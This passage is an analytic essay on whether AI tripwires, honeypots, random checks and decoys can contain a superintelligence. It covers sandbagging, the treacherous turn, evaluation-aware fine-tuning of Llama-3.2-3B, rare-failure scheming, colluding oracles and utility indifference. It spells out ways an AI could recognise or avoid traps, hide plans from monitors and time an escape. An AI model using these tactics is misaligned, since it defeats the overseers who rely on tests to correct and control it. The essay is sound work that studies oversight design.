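That qualification matters because, at the Earth's surface, general relativity and Newton's theory differ by about one part in a billion, which no webcam would show. The superintelligence could think of both theories but couldn't choose between them from the video. Likewise, a boxed AI might imagine every trap its keepers could have set without knowing which ones they had set.

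The people in the story also have half a billion years to think, while only three days pass for the aliens between their first conversation with humanity and the escape. That is a speed advantage of about sixty billion to one. Vinge's prisoner had an advantage of only a million to one, but also relied on years of ordinary thought. Both stories make it plausible that a fast thinker would find out about its keepers and influence them, but in neither does the prisoner face a trap designed to catch it.

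### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People often conflate three claims: that an AI might identify a particular trap, that it might treat every temptation as a possible trap without knowing which ones are, and that it might disable the mechanism. Elektor's *Can We Control Superior Artificial Intelligence?*, a press report on Bostrom's views, warns that a superintelligence "may become aware of the tripwires and disable them". But knowing about a tripwire doesn't guarantee being able to disable it, just as a burglar can know all about a bank's alarm and have no way to turn it off.

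General suspicion requires the least intelligence. Wild rats avoid much poisoned bait because they are wary of unfamiliar food. In *That Alien Message*, people work out that their universe is probably a simulation. They have no evidence of a tripwire, but they decide not to look for bugs in the simulation in case they shut themselves down.

Bostrom proposed using several oracles to check each other's answers. He assumed that each oracle would infer from its knowledge of human society that the others existed, but he thought designers might still manage to hide some details of how the others worked. Similarly, an AI can be sure that tripwires exist without knowing where they are.

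A behaviour tripwire can be a honeypot, such as a fake network socket. A suspicious AI can avoid the fake without identifying it, by never touching any socket. But then it also stays offline, as its designers wanted, for as long as it remains suspicious. If it could identify the fake, it could use a real socket with confidence.

A detector on a real channel is harder to avoid. An AI that knows exactly how a radio detector works will still set it off if it transmits, so it has to find a channel that nobody is watching or disable the detector. Disabling a simple device may be difficult even for a very intelligent system. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* favours "dumb" precautions for this reason: an oracle could conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock using a blinking light, but without limbs it can't break down a wall.

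The science writer Brian Clegg raised a similar doubt in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 13*. He felt Bostrom had given too little thought to pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. This would be hard for an AI to block from inside a box, but it may be able to influence whoever has to decide to do it.

**Capability tripwires.** An AI can get past a capability test by *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability. In Yudkowsky's story, humanity does this by pretending to be stupid. An AI that can identify the tests can fail them while doing its other work well. Bostrom described a similar trick, in which a dishonest oracle might answer correctly only when it believes people could check the answer.

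An AI that can't tell tests from ordinary work has to hold back all the time. This makes it less useful, much like a system stunted by design, and its designers may replace it with one that performs better. Failing convincingly also takes some skill, because weaker systems tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. The AI has to imitate this pattern and guess what score would set off the alarm. It might instead disable the tripwire by changing the recorded scores, but it would need access to the records or to the people who keep them.

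An AI also can't sandbag until it understands that a high score has consequences. If developers test it frequently from the start, they will have an accurate record of its abilities up to that point, and may notice if its progress suddenly stops.

Content tripwires are the hardest case for the objection that a superintelligence would see through any trap. Bostrom's alarm for the first intention to deceive relies on the AI having to think of hiding a plan before it can hide one, however intelligent it is. If the overseers can read the AI's reasoning, thinking about their traps or planning to disable the monitor may itself set off the alarm.

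An AI could still evade the monitor if it learned about it before having anything to hide, for instance because its makers asked it to help design one. That knowledge would not be suspicious, and the later step from knowing about the monitor to hiding from it could be small enough for the monitor to miss.

Concealment could also arise without a plan. Suppose programmers modify an AI after every alarm until the alarms stop. They may have removed the bad intentions, or they may have produced an AI whose intentions the monitor can't read. In the second case, the AI never decided to hide anything, so the monitor could not have caught it planning to. This risk depends on how well the overseers can read the AI's thoughts, which was already the main difficulty with content tripwires, and not on whether the AI is smarter than they are.

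Bostrom thought a superintelligence might avoid tripwires as well as disable them. He wrote that it would be hard for people to assure themselves that a superintelligence could not subvert "any tripwire devised by the human intellect". This claim is about how confident designers can be. It is easier to defend than a prediction that the AI will succeed, because a tripwire might hold even if nobody had good grounds for relying on it.

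### Does smarter mean it sees through any trap?

Suppose a technician has two identical sockets, one connected to the internet and the other to a shutdown switch. She tosses a coin to decide which goes on the left. If everything the AI can observe is the same either way, it has no better than a 50% chance of picking the internet socket, however intelligent it is.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why. If E is everything the AI has observed, then after observing it:

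odds that the left socket is a trap = prior odds × P(E if it is a trap) / P(E if it is real)

If E is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Yudkowsky acknowledges this limit in *That Alien Message*, where he writes that an observer learns nothing about a quantity from a bit of data that has exactly zero correlation with it. So an AI that is smarter than its overseers won't necessarily see through every trap they set.

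But a smarter AI can make better use of any evidence. Suppose there are ten independent clues, such as a slightly newer cable or an odd delay of a few milliseconds, and each is 1.5 times as likely if the socket is a trap. One clue raises the AI's confidence that it's a trap from 50% to 60%. All ten multiply the odds by about 58 and raise it to 98%. A person might overlook every one of them. The designers would have to remove clues they can't see, and they have no good way to check that they got them all.

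Overseers also can't fake an opportunity they can't imagine. They set baits in places they have thought of, such as network sockets, but real weaknesses are often ones they have overlooked. Suppose a superintelligence discovers a way to send signals that depends on physics unknown to its overseers. It can be fairly sure they didn't plant the opportunity, because they wouldn't have known how. A trap and a real opportunity then no longer look the same to the system, because it is smarter than its overseers.

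This seems to be the best reason to believe the see-through objection about a system far beyond human ability, but it has limits. The AI needs to know what its keepers know, and they may have had help from another AI. A detector they installed for some other purpose might also pick up the new signal.

An AI that can't tell the sockets apart can still leave both alone. Whether it does depends on what it stands to gain and lose. If q is the probability that a socket is a trap, G is the value of escaping and L is the loss from being caught, then using the socket is worthwhile if (1 − q)G is greater than qL. If G is ten times L, that holds when q is below about 91%, but if L is ten times G, q must be below about 9%. Greater intelligence improves the AI's estimate of q but doesn't determine how much it cares about escaping or being caught. The overseers can also influence q, for example by adding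 decoys.

### What the computability result proves

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate. They divided containment into two problems. The *harming problem* is to decide whether a program R, given input D, will harm people. The *control problem* is to let R run if it won't harm people and to stop it if it will. Solving the control problem requires solving the harming problem first.

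The proof that the harming problem has no general solution relies on the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no procedure answers this correctly for every program and every input. Alfonseca and colleagues reasoned as follows:

1. Take any program T and input I, and assume that running T on I is harmless in itself.
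2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if that ever finishes, runs a routine that harms people.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T halts on I.
4. A perfect harm-checker could therefore determine whether any program halts, which is impossible. So there is no perfect harm-checker.

To apply this to a superintelligence, they assumed it could run any program that any computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. They concluded that no procedure could solve the containment problem.

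The result rules out a procedure that gives the right answer in every case, but not one that gives the right answer in particular cases. For example, it's easy to see that a program that prints the date and stops will halt. Engineers also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, in safety-critical systems such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues replied that this works only for very restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence would need to be unrestricted to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about engineering and usefulness that the theorem doesn't establish.

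Their standard of containment is also much stricter than a tripwire needs, because the controller must stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A controller that stops everything is easy to build and perfectly safe, but useless. A tripwire can fall between these two controllers, with some false alarms.

A tripwire also doesn't have to predict what a program will do. A monitor can let T, the program in the proof, run without first working out whether it will halt, then cut the power if the harmful routine begins. This is easy because the routine is an explicit, recognisable operation. Real-world harm is often harder to recognise, and the monitor may detect it too late. These are serious difficulties for tripwires, but they are unrelated to the halting problem.

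Alfonseca and colleagues also applied Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. They argued that no general procedure can decide whether a machine is superintelligent, so people might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived. A capability tripwire only requires a narrower check, such as whether a particular system scored above 80 on a particular test. A computer can do that, but the check doesn't establish whether 80 was the right threshold.

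The theorem doesn't depend on intelligence, and the program in the proof could be very stupid. Even a superintelligence has no general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary monitoring program will ever shut it down, although it may find a particular monitor easy to predict. So the theorem doesn't show that any given AI will escape a given trap, or even know the trap is there.

Alfonseca and colleagues noted that people use their phones every day, confident that opening an app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, even though they have no proof. They did not think it obvious that people could have the same confidence about a superintelligence, and wrote that computability theory cannot settle whether they can.

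## What it shows when a system avoids a trap

If a laboratory leaves a fake network socket in its AI's box for a year and the AI never touches it, the AI may have no interest in the internet, or it may want to escape and have guessed that the socket is a trap. The see-through objection therefore also matters to operators who haven't caught anything, because they have to decide how much to trust the AI's clean record.

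### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from chapter 8 of his 2014 book, Bostrom tells a story in which AI becomes safer for years. A driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires at innocent people, but these accidents come from poor judgement, and smarter systems have fewer of them. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Researchers then build a promising general AI and test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It behaves better and better as its intelligence grows, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

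Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is the possibility that an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against its makers later. A weak AI that doesn't share its makers' goals still has a reason to cooperate, because they would shut down or alter a hostile system. It loses that reason once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. A safe AI and a treacherous one may therefore behave identically throughout testing, including by ignoring a honeypot.

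Bostrom warned against interpreting the idea too narrowly, since an AI may not need to survive the tests. If it expects its makers to replace it with a system that has similar goals, it might malfunction in some reassuring way. Engineers studying the failure would think they had learned something valuable and trust their next design more.

In another variant, the AI has nothing to hide during the tests. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and making money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. An early honeypot would not have revealed this plan because the AI didn't have it yet. So even a trap that the AI can't recognise gives evidence only about the AI at the time of the test.

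### How much one pass is worth

Bayes's rule gave the AI's odds that a socket was a trap. It also gives the operators' odds that an AI is unsafe after it has left a trap alone:

odds that it is unsafe = prior odds × P(an unsafe system passes) / P(a safe system passes)

Here, an unsafe system is one that would take a real opportunity of the kind the bait imitates. Suppose for now that a safe system never touches the bait, and that the operators initially think there is a 30% chance their system is unsafe. Out of a thousand such systems, 300 would be unsafe. A trap that catches 90% of unsafe systems would let 30 of them pass, along with all 700 safe ones. The probability that a system that passes is unsafe is therefore 30/730, or about 4%.

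If the trap catches only 5% of unsafe systems, 285 of them pass. The probability that a system that passed is unsafe then falls only to 285/985, or about 29%, so the operators have learned almost nothing from watching the socket for a year.

The same socket might catch most unsafe systems that know little about computer security, but hardly any that have read about honeypots. Operators could estimate the catch rate by trying the trap on weaker systems that they know to be unsafe, but weaker systems are more likely to fall for it, so the estimate would be too high for the system they are worried about.

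### Why more traps may not help

One remedy is to set more traps. If each independently catches 5% of unsafe systems, 45 passes lower the probability that a system is unsafe to about 4%, the same as one pass on the good trap. But independence means that an unsafe system that has avoided 44 traps still has a 5% chance of being caught by the next. This is plausible if it avoided them by luck, but not if it recognised them.

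Now suppose that half of unsafe systems see through every trap, while each trap catches 90% of the others. Of the original thousand AIs, 150 are unsafe and always pass, as do the 700 safe ones. So however many traps an AI passes, the probability that it is unsafe never falls below 150/850, or about 18%.

| Traps passed | Each catches 90%, independently | Each catches 5%, independently | Half of unsafe systems see through all traps; each trap catches 90% of the rest |
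|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 28.9% | 19.1% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 20.4% | 17.6% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.3% | 17.6% |

A hundred weak but independent traps are more useful than a hundred much better ones that the same systems can recognise, so operators gain more from varying their traps than from adding copies of one.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a general version of this limit for systems whose behaviour can depend on anything they observe that is correlated with being tested. If two such systems have different goals but behave identically in every situation the tests cover, and differently elsewhere, any set of test results is equally likely from either. No rule for interpreting the results can therefore distinguish them, and collecting more results of the same kind doesn't help.

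The proof is short because it assumes such a pair exists. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a particular AI is to be the unsafe member of the pair. It explains why the probability in the example may never reach zero, but the figure of 18% comes entirely from the assumption that half of unsafe systems see through every trap.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava. All 1,000 test layouts have a bridge with blue guardrails, but in real use the guardrails are there only half the time. A robust agent avoids the lava everywhere. A fragile agent relies on the guardrails and fails without them. A third agent favors shorter routes and takes a risky shortcut whenever it detects too few blue tiles. All three would cross safely in the tests. The third agent makes something like a treacherous turn, and it needs only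 enough intelligence to measure how many tiles are blue.

Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, behave this way. It complied perfectly when the context explicitly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the same information was only implied. Since he trained the model to do this, the experiment shows that such a system is possible, but not whether one would arise by accident.

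Another of his results is more encouraging for the operators. The less information an AI has about whether it is in a test, the less its behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in real use. For example, if tests and real situations are equally common and the AI can guess correctly 60% of the time which one it is in, it can misbehave at most 20 percentage points more often in real use than in tests. If it misbehaves whenever it guesses that the situation is real, it will do so in 60% of real situations but also in 40% of tests, so it would soon reveal itself.

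But an AI may be able to pass tests without distinguishing them from real use. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* describes a "rare failure" strategy, in which the AI misbehaves on a small, arbitrarily chosen fraction of its tasks. This works because testing an AI on as many inputs as it will meet in use would be too expensive, so developers might test only 0.1% as many. With a thousand tests and a million real tasks, an AI that misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of doing so during testing, but is almost certain to do so in use. The strategy fails if the AI will get only a few real opportunities, because an AI that misbehaves so rarely would probably miss them all.

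### Danaher's objection

Bostrom's argument might seem to make testing pointless, since it implies that passing a test proves little. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compared it with an argument that *sceptical theists* make in the philosophy of religion. Much suffering seems to serve no purpose, and some philosophers infer that it probably serves none, which would be evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to judge whether suffering is necessary for some greater good.

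Danaher thought that Bostrom blocked a similar inference. People who trust testing infer that an AI that has seemed benevolent in many realistic tests probably is benevolent. Bostrom replies that a much more intelligent mind could have a longer-term plan than people can follow.

Danaher pointed out that, on this view, IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson or Google's self-driving car might already be concealing its intelligence. He also compared Bostrom's position to that of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. People rightly ignore this doubt in everyday life. One possible conclusion is that the treacherous turn is an absurd standard, so developers should revise or abandon it and continue with cautious testing. Another is that Bostrom is right but didn't go far enough, and people should stop AI research altogether.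 Danaher didn't choose between them, but asked how likely a scenario must be before it deserves this much weight.

The comparison with Hume's problem of induction is weaker than it looks. Unlike the sunrise, a treacherous AI's good behavior depends on the possibility that somebody is watching. Tests of such an AI are therefore a biased sample of its behavior, like restaurant inspections that the owner knows about in advance. Somebody can distrust the tests without doubting induction in general.

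The Bayesian example also resolves the worry about Watson. The 18% floor is high because, before any tests, there was a 15% probability that the AI was both unsafe and able to see through every trap. For Watson this probability is tiny. If it were one in a million, the floor would also be about one in a million, and passing tests would be good evidence of safety. People can therefore take the treacherous turn seriously without suspecting every computer equally. The difficult cases are systems that might be able to recognise tests, particularly if they might also be hiding that ability.

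In a 2014 version of the argument, Danaher guessed that Bostrom, as a Bayesian, would accept that a lot of reassuring evidence should make a treacherous turn seem much less likely, though Danaher couldn't find this point in the chapter. A commenter in an online discussion of Bostrom's book replied that Danaher implicitly treated each safety test as independent information. A test checks only whether the AI gives the right answers, and an unsafe AI imitating a safe one will give them too. The commenter concluded that confidence in an AI's safety can't exceed one minus the probability that it is unsafe and mimicking safety.

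In the example, that puts the ceiling at 85%. The true ceiling is lower, at 700/850 or about 82%, because the tests remove the other unsafe systems and mimics then make up a larger share of the rest. The commenter's formula is exact if it uses the probability of mimicry after testing.

The criticism is fair when applied to Danaher's guess about Bostrom, which assumes that more tests would keep helping, but it only slightly weakens Danaher's main argument. Danaher complained that if Bostrom was right, no amount of testing could rule out a treacherous turn. The commenter agreed that testing has a limit, but didn't find this absurd and took it as a reason to seek other evidence, such as proofs about the AI's architecture that don't depend on running it.

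### When the AI takes the bait

Some safe systems will touch the bait by accident, so a single touch doesn't prove that an AI is unsafe. If 1% of safe systems touch it, an alarm from the trap that catches 90% of unsafe systems raises the probability that the AI is unsafe from 30% to about 97%. An alarm from the trap that catches 5% still raises it to 68%, but a pass on that trap lowers it only to 29%.

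Avoiding a trap is strong evidence that a system is safe only if unsafe systems rarely avoid it, so this evidence weakens as AIs get better at recognising traps. If safe systems rarely set off an alarm, an alarm is strong evidence that a system is unsafe. A more intelligent AI may set off fewer alarms, but that doesn't make an alarm weaker evidence when it happens.

Redwood Research makes the same point about *behavioural red-teaming*, in which testers search for inputs that make a model do something very bad. In its example, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is "scheming", or intentionally trying to subvert safety measures. The developer wants to block 95% of scheming models, which leaves a 1% chance of releasing one, while blocking only 10% of other models. The test then needs a *Bayes factor* of about 20, meaning that a model that isn't scheming must be about 20 times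 as likely to pass as one that is.

According to the article, red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2 but was unlikely to reach 10. A factor of 2 would lower the developer's 20% only to 11%, while a factor of 20 would lower it to about 1%. Even a method that correctly classifies 90% of both kinds of model has a factor of only 9.

Alarms can also be ambiguous. A model that writes code with a security hole may have done so by mistake, and testers who search hard enough may find an input that makes even a safe model misbehave. A series of coordinated acts is harder to dismiss. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that exploits a flaw, lies about what its code did and tries to send messages to another copy of itself. Developers can design their systems so that any escape would require such incriminating steps.

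### Evidence that could break the tie

Once an AI has passed many traps, operators need other evidence to help distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one that sees through traps. A scan of the AI's internal workings might provide it. Suppose the scan flags 80% of unsafe systems that see through every trap and 10% of safe ones. Extra honeypots alone could not lower the probability that the AI is unsafe below 18%. Starting from there, a clean scan would lower it to about 4.5%, and a flag would raise it to 63%.

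These figures are based on the assumption that an AI that is good at avoiding traps is no better than others at fooling the scan. Bostrom doubted this. In passages that Danaher quotes, he suggested that an AI might realise it could be under surveillance and adjust its thinking, perhaps disguising its plans as a harmless process. Santos-Grueiro considers internal evidence a possible way to separate systems that behave alike, but researchers have yet to establish which internal features correspond to robustly good behaviour.

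Other people also have to believe the scan. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to be broadly convincing. A developer might cancel a release because of a suspicious scan, but a rival or a government might not be convinced until it saw the model do something wrong.

Developers who have kept earlier versions of an AI can also set the same traps for versions that were too weak to recognise them. If those versions understood the bait and still left it alone, that is more reassuring than the finished system doing the same, although the AI's goals, or its ideas about how to achieve them, may have changed since.

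If early versions of an AI fell for the traps and later ones avoided them, the developers need to know what changed in between. They may have trained the AI on examples of the traps. Redwood Research warns that this training might teach a scheming model to distinguish artificial situations from real ones, or to be more careful whenever a situation looks artificial. Avoiding later traps would then be very weak evidence that the model is safe.

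The training data may also show whether the AI has read about the traps. Evidence that it hasn't makes it more likely that the traps would have caught it if its goals were unsafe, so the tests it has already passed would count for more. That evidence doesn't show by itself that its goals are safe.

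## Traps that do not depend on secrecy

Overseers can catch an AI that knows all about honeypots if they decide what to check only after it has acted. The AI can't find such a trap in advance, however intelligent it is, because the trap doesn't exist yet. Other proposals also let the AI know that it may be tested, and rely on its uncertainty about which opportunities are real or on giving it no reason to evade the test. Each of these approaches has some other requirement that may be as hard to meet as keeping the AI ignorant.

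### Checking answers at random

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that an oracle's keepers verify some of its answers, picking them at random after the oracle has given them. The oracle can know the whole procedure, including the number of checks, but not which answers will be checked.

The keepers do need a source of randomness that the oracle can't predict or influence. Dice thrown in another room would do, but a random-number program on the oracle's own computer might not.

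Suppose an oracle has given a million answers, and 3,000 of them (0.3%) are false. If the keepers check 1,000 answers, the chance of finding no false ones is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that less than 0.3% of the answers are false. Checking 1,000 answers gives almost the same assurance when the oracle has given a billion, so the method takes little work.

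But the oracle may need to lie only once. If one decisive lie is hidden among the million answers, 1,000 checks have a 0.1% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the keepers would have to check 950,000 answers. They could improve their odds by checking only the answers that matter most. If there are 10,000 of those and the lie is among them, 1,000 checks have a 10% chance of finding it. But a clever oracle might put the lie in an answer that seems unimportant, where the keepers wouldn't look.

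The keepers also have to check an answer before acting on it. If they build a design in January and learn in March that it was sabotaged, they can identify who was responsible but can't prevent the harm it has already done.

Bostrom pointed out a more basic limit. Random checks let people trust a set of answers without the work of verifying each one, but they don't help with answers that nobody can verify. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line even if no mathematician could have found it, but nobody can check a prediction about how a new constitution will work over the next century. An oracle that understands this difference can lie about politics while answering mathematical questions truthfully.

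Some questions whose answers seem impossible to check can be made checkable by spending more. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an oracle that recommends one research project from a list. If people fund only that project, they have nothing to compare it with, but they could also fund another project picked at random and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The judges who compare the projects can be entirely subjective, so the oracle has a reason to choose projects they will like, which are not necessarily good ones.

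### How many decoys are enough?

A fake network socket can deter an AI that knows about fake sockets, provided it can't tell which ones are fake. If waiting is worth nothing to the AI, the earlier rule applies, and the AI acts when (1 − q)G is greater than qL, where q is the chance of a trap, G the gain from a real opportunity and L the loss from being caught. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate this rule.

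Suppose G is 100 and L is 10, so the AI acts if q is below about 91%. To deter an AI that can't tell decoys from real opportunities, the overseers need more than ten decoys for every real opportunity.

Now suppose there are exactly ten decoys per real opportunity, and the AI notices something about one socket that is 20 times as likely if the socket is real than if it is a decoy. The odds that the socket is a trap fall from 10:1 to 1:2, so q falls to one third. Acting is now worth about 63 to the AI on average, so it acts.

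The overseers can make up for this by adding decoys. If the AI's evidence favours "real" by a factor of K, they need more than K × G / L decoys for each real opportunity:

| Strength of the AI's evidence (K) | Decoys needed if G = 100, L = 10 | Decoys needed if G = 100, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | more than 10 | more than 1 |
| 20 | more than 200 | more than 20 |
| 58 | more than 580 | more than 58 |
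| 1,000 | more than 10,000 | more than 1,000 |

The third row corresponds to ten independent clues worth 1.5 to 1 each, such as a slightly newer cable. On this model, seeing through a trap is a matter of degree. Deterring an AI with twice as much evidence takes twice as many decoys, so the see-through objection becomes the claim that K will grow faster than overseers can build decoys.

That claim is quite plausible if the decoys are all alike. A fake socket is easy to copy a thousand times, but a flaw in the design would let the AI recognize every copy. The overseers have a better option for a channel that the AI needs for its work, which is to hold every message it sends and choose at random which ones to inspect before releasing them. The AI can't learn from the channel which messages they will inspect, because they haven't decided yet, so K is 1.

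Neither method covers an opportunity that the overseers have never imagined. An AI that finds one can take q to be close to zero.

Decoys can also fail against a patient AI. Suppose there are 250 decoys per real opportunity, which is enough when the AI's evidence favours "real" by 20 to 1 at most, as it usually does. If the evidence reaches 1,000 to 1 for one real opportunity in a hundred, the AI can ignore the others and wait for that one, where q is only 20%. The overseers therefore have to plan for the strongest evidence the AI will ever get, which they can't easily estimate.

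The overseers may also misjudge what the AI has to lose. An AI that expects to be replaced next month loses at most a month if it is caught now. If that reduces L from 10 to 1, they need more than a hundred decoys per real opportunity even when the AI has no evidence.

By the same rule, random checks are a weak deterrent against a single lie. If the chance of a check is 0.1%, the penalty for being caught must be more than 999 times the gain from a successful lie to deter the oracle.

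### Giving the AI more to lose

Designers could try to change G and L instead of building more decoys. Bostrom imagined an AI whose final goal is that nobody ever presses a certain red button in a bunker. The button needn't be connected to anything, and could even be made of Play-Doh. The AI only has to believe that cooperating is more likely than rebelling to keep the button unpressed.

Bostrom's more developed proposal was to reward an impatient AI with secret numerical keys, the first of which would give it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have. He claimed that such an AI would always cooperate if it thought that rebelling carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next key and cooperating carried less than a 1% risk.

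Suppose an AI that loses the next key gets nothing afterwards either. Cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801 of the maximum, even if the AI never receives a second key. Rebelling is worth at most 0.98, even if the AI captures every key. The margin is very small, but it means that a trap with only a 2% chance of working would deter this AI, whereas the AI in the decoy example is not deterred by a 90% chance.

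Bostrom noted that the AI might not trust its operators to reward it. They could change their minds, raise the standard it has to meet, fail to notice that it has met the standard, or fall ill. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that they won't deliver the next key, cooperating is worth at most 0.95. Stealing the keys at a 2% risk is worth at least 0.97, so now it should steal them.

The scheme also assumes that operators can tell good work from bad, since otherwise they will reward whatever looks good. And it works only if designers can give the AI this unusual goal, because without it the keys will have no value to the AI.

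### Worlds inside worlds

Designers could use an entire simulated world as a decoy. A single simulation is unlikely to fool an AI that knows people might put it in one, but designers could nest several. An AI that broke out of the first would then find itself in a second that looks like the laboratory's computer network. If it started copying itself to other machines there, its makers would know what it would have done after a real escape. Even an AI that knows about this arrangement can't be sure, however many times it escapes, that it has reached the real world.

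Each layer has to convince an AI that may be much better than the layer's designers at noticing its flaws. The second world would need fake staff, fake email and a fake internet, and a single clue could be as strong as the thousand-to-one evidence in the table. The AI also needs real data to do useful work on real problems, and that data helps it judge whether a world is real.

In Bostrom's idea of *anthropic capture*, an AI restrains itself because it suspects that someone is simulating it, so its designers don't have to build a trap. A mature civilisation could create great numbers of simulated worlds. An AI that has only just become superintelligent uses a small fraction of one planet's resources, so simulating it would take much less computation than simulating one that has spread between galaxies. If a reasonable share of mature civilisations simulated AIs at this early stage, most AIs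 that seemed to be at that stage would be simulated. A newly built AI could therefore think it quite likely that it was in a simulation.

Whether this restrains the AI depends on its goals. Suppose it wants only forty-five virtual paperclips, one of Bostrom's examples, and thinks there is a 90% chance that it is in a simulation whose makers reward cooperation. If its real makers would also reward cooperation, then cooperating gets it the paperclips in either case, while escaping might lose them if it is in the simulation.

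Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one equally. If its world is real, escaping might let it make 10^20 of them. If it is in a simulation, it can perhaps get a thousand by behaving well. Even if it is 99.9999% sure it is in a simulation, escaping is worth 10^14 paperclips on average, far more than a thousand. Bostrom concluded that an AI with an insatiable goal might act much as if it were certain its world was real.

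Bostrom thought an AI with modest goals might obey a limit if it suspected that it was in a simulation and that the simulator would enforce the limit. Even if no simulator existed, a line in the sand could then be "a stronger restraint than a two-foot-thick solid steel door", even for an AI powerful enough to take over the world.

However, the AI also has to believe that most simulators would reward it for cooperating with its makers, and nothing guarantees that it will. Simulators who study how AIs escape might prefer an AI that tries to, and an AI that believed in such simulators would have a reason to break out. The EA Forum's *Anthropic capture* classifies the idea as a method of capability control, but the method gives designers very little control because they can't inspect the hypothetical simulators and may not know what the AI believes about them.

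### Oracles that check one another

Bostrom proposed showing people an answer only if several slightly different oracles agree on it. This check doesn't require people to understand the answer.

Comparing the oracles' answers can work because a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Suppose a question has 1,000 plausible wrong answers, and two dishonest oracles each pick one independently to suit their own purposes. The chance that they agree is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that three would all agree is one in a million. If an oracle wants people to read its answer and expects the others to tell the truth, it does best to tell the truth too.

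The calculation fails if the oracles have the same goal. Two oracles built by the same team from similar data may have similar faults, and each may be able to work out which lie would be best for both. They could then coordinate without communicating, as two separated friends do when they both go to the station clock. Differences between the oracles help only if they make the oracles' goals or reasoning different enough, and designers would have to know which differences do that.

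Oracles can also cooperate on an answer when people use them to get around a safety limit. Armstrong and O'Rourke analysed this with a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a list of permitted answers. Suppose its keepers are confident that messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half is one of 32 harmless messages, but a few of the 1,024 combinations might persuade the reader to release both oracles.

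Armstrong and O'Rourke recommended asking such questions only if people can verify the first half on its own. People would then reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second, so the first could gain nothing from what the second did. If people can check only the complete answer, they have to read the dangerous message to check it.

The same problem can arise with one oracle that answers many questions. If it maximizes its total reward over a year, it can spread a dangerous message over a hundred harmless replies. So Armstrong and O'Rourke required that the oracle maximize only the reward for its next answer.

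### Making the AI indifferent

All of these methods are meant to make evading the trap difficult or unrewarding, but they leave the AI with a reason to evade it. Another approach is to remove that reason.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with explosives attached to it and a person in a nearby room ready to detonate them at the slightest hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would treat this as a small extra difficulty and take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before defecting. But an AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off would have no reason to take that step, and would probably skip it because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail. The person could then blow it up.

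Armstrong's method requires a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible world according to how much the AI values it. It also requires connecting the detonator to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always lets the explosives go off but occasionally stops them. The designers then change the AI's values with one rule. For worlds with the same history up to the measurement:

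new value of a world with an explosion = its old value − average old value of the worlds with an explosion + average old value of the worlds without one

For example, suppose the AI has defected and somebody has pressed the button. The future is worth 100 to the AI if the explosives fail and 0 if they go off. The rule adds 100 to the second figure, making the two equal. If the AI had cooperated and somebody had pressed the button anyway, the figures might have been 20 and 0, and the rule would have added 20. In either case, the AI loses nothing by being blown up. It still prefers the history in which it defected to the one in which it cooperated, because the method doesn't change its other preferences, including the bad ones.

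Armstrong proved that, until the measurement, such an AI makes the same decisions whatever the probability of an explosion. The designers don't have to understand the AI's goals, define what would count as defecting, or hide anything. The AI can know where the explosives are, who holds the detonator, and why nobody has told it to leave them alone.

He preferred a quantum measurement partly because its probability stays fixed. If the AI could work out in advance that the explosives were certain to go off, the rule would have to average over worlds that were impossible. That would mean dividing zero by zero, which might make the AI malfunction.

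In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an online discussion of the method, a commenter suggested a simpler version. Designers could set the probability the AI assigns to an explosion to zero, and it would then ignore the explosives just as people ignore dragons. Armstrong agreed that the effect would be the same, but he didn't want a developing superintelligence to believe something impossible. It might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and try to correct them. His own version leaves the AI's beliefs accurate and changes only its values.

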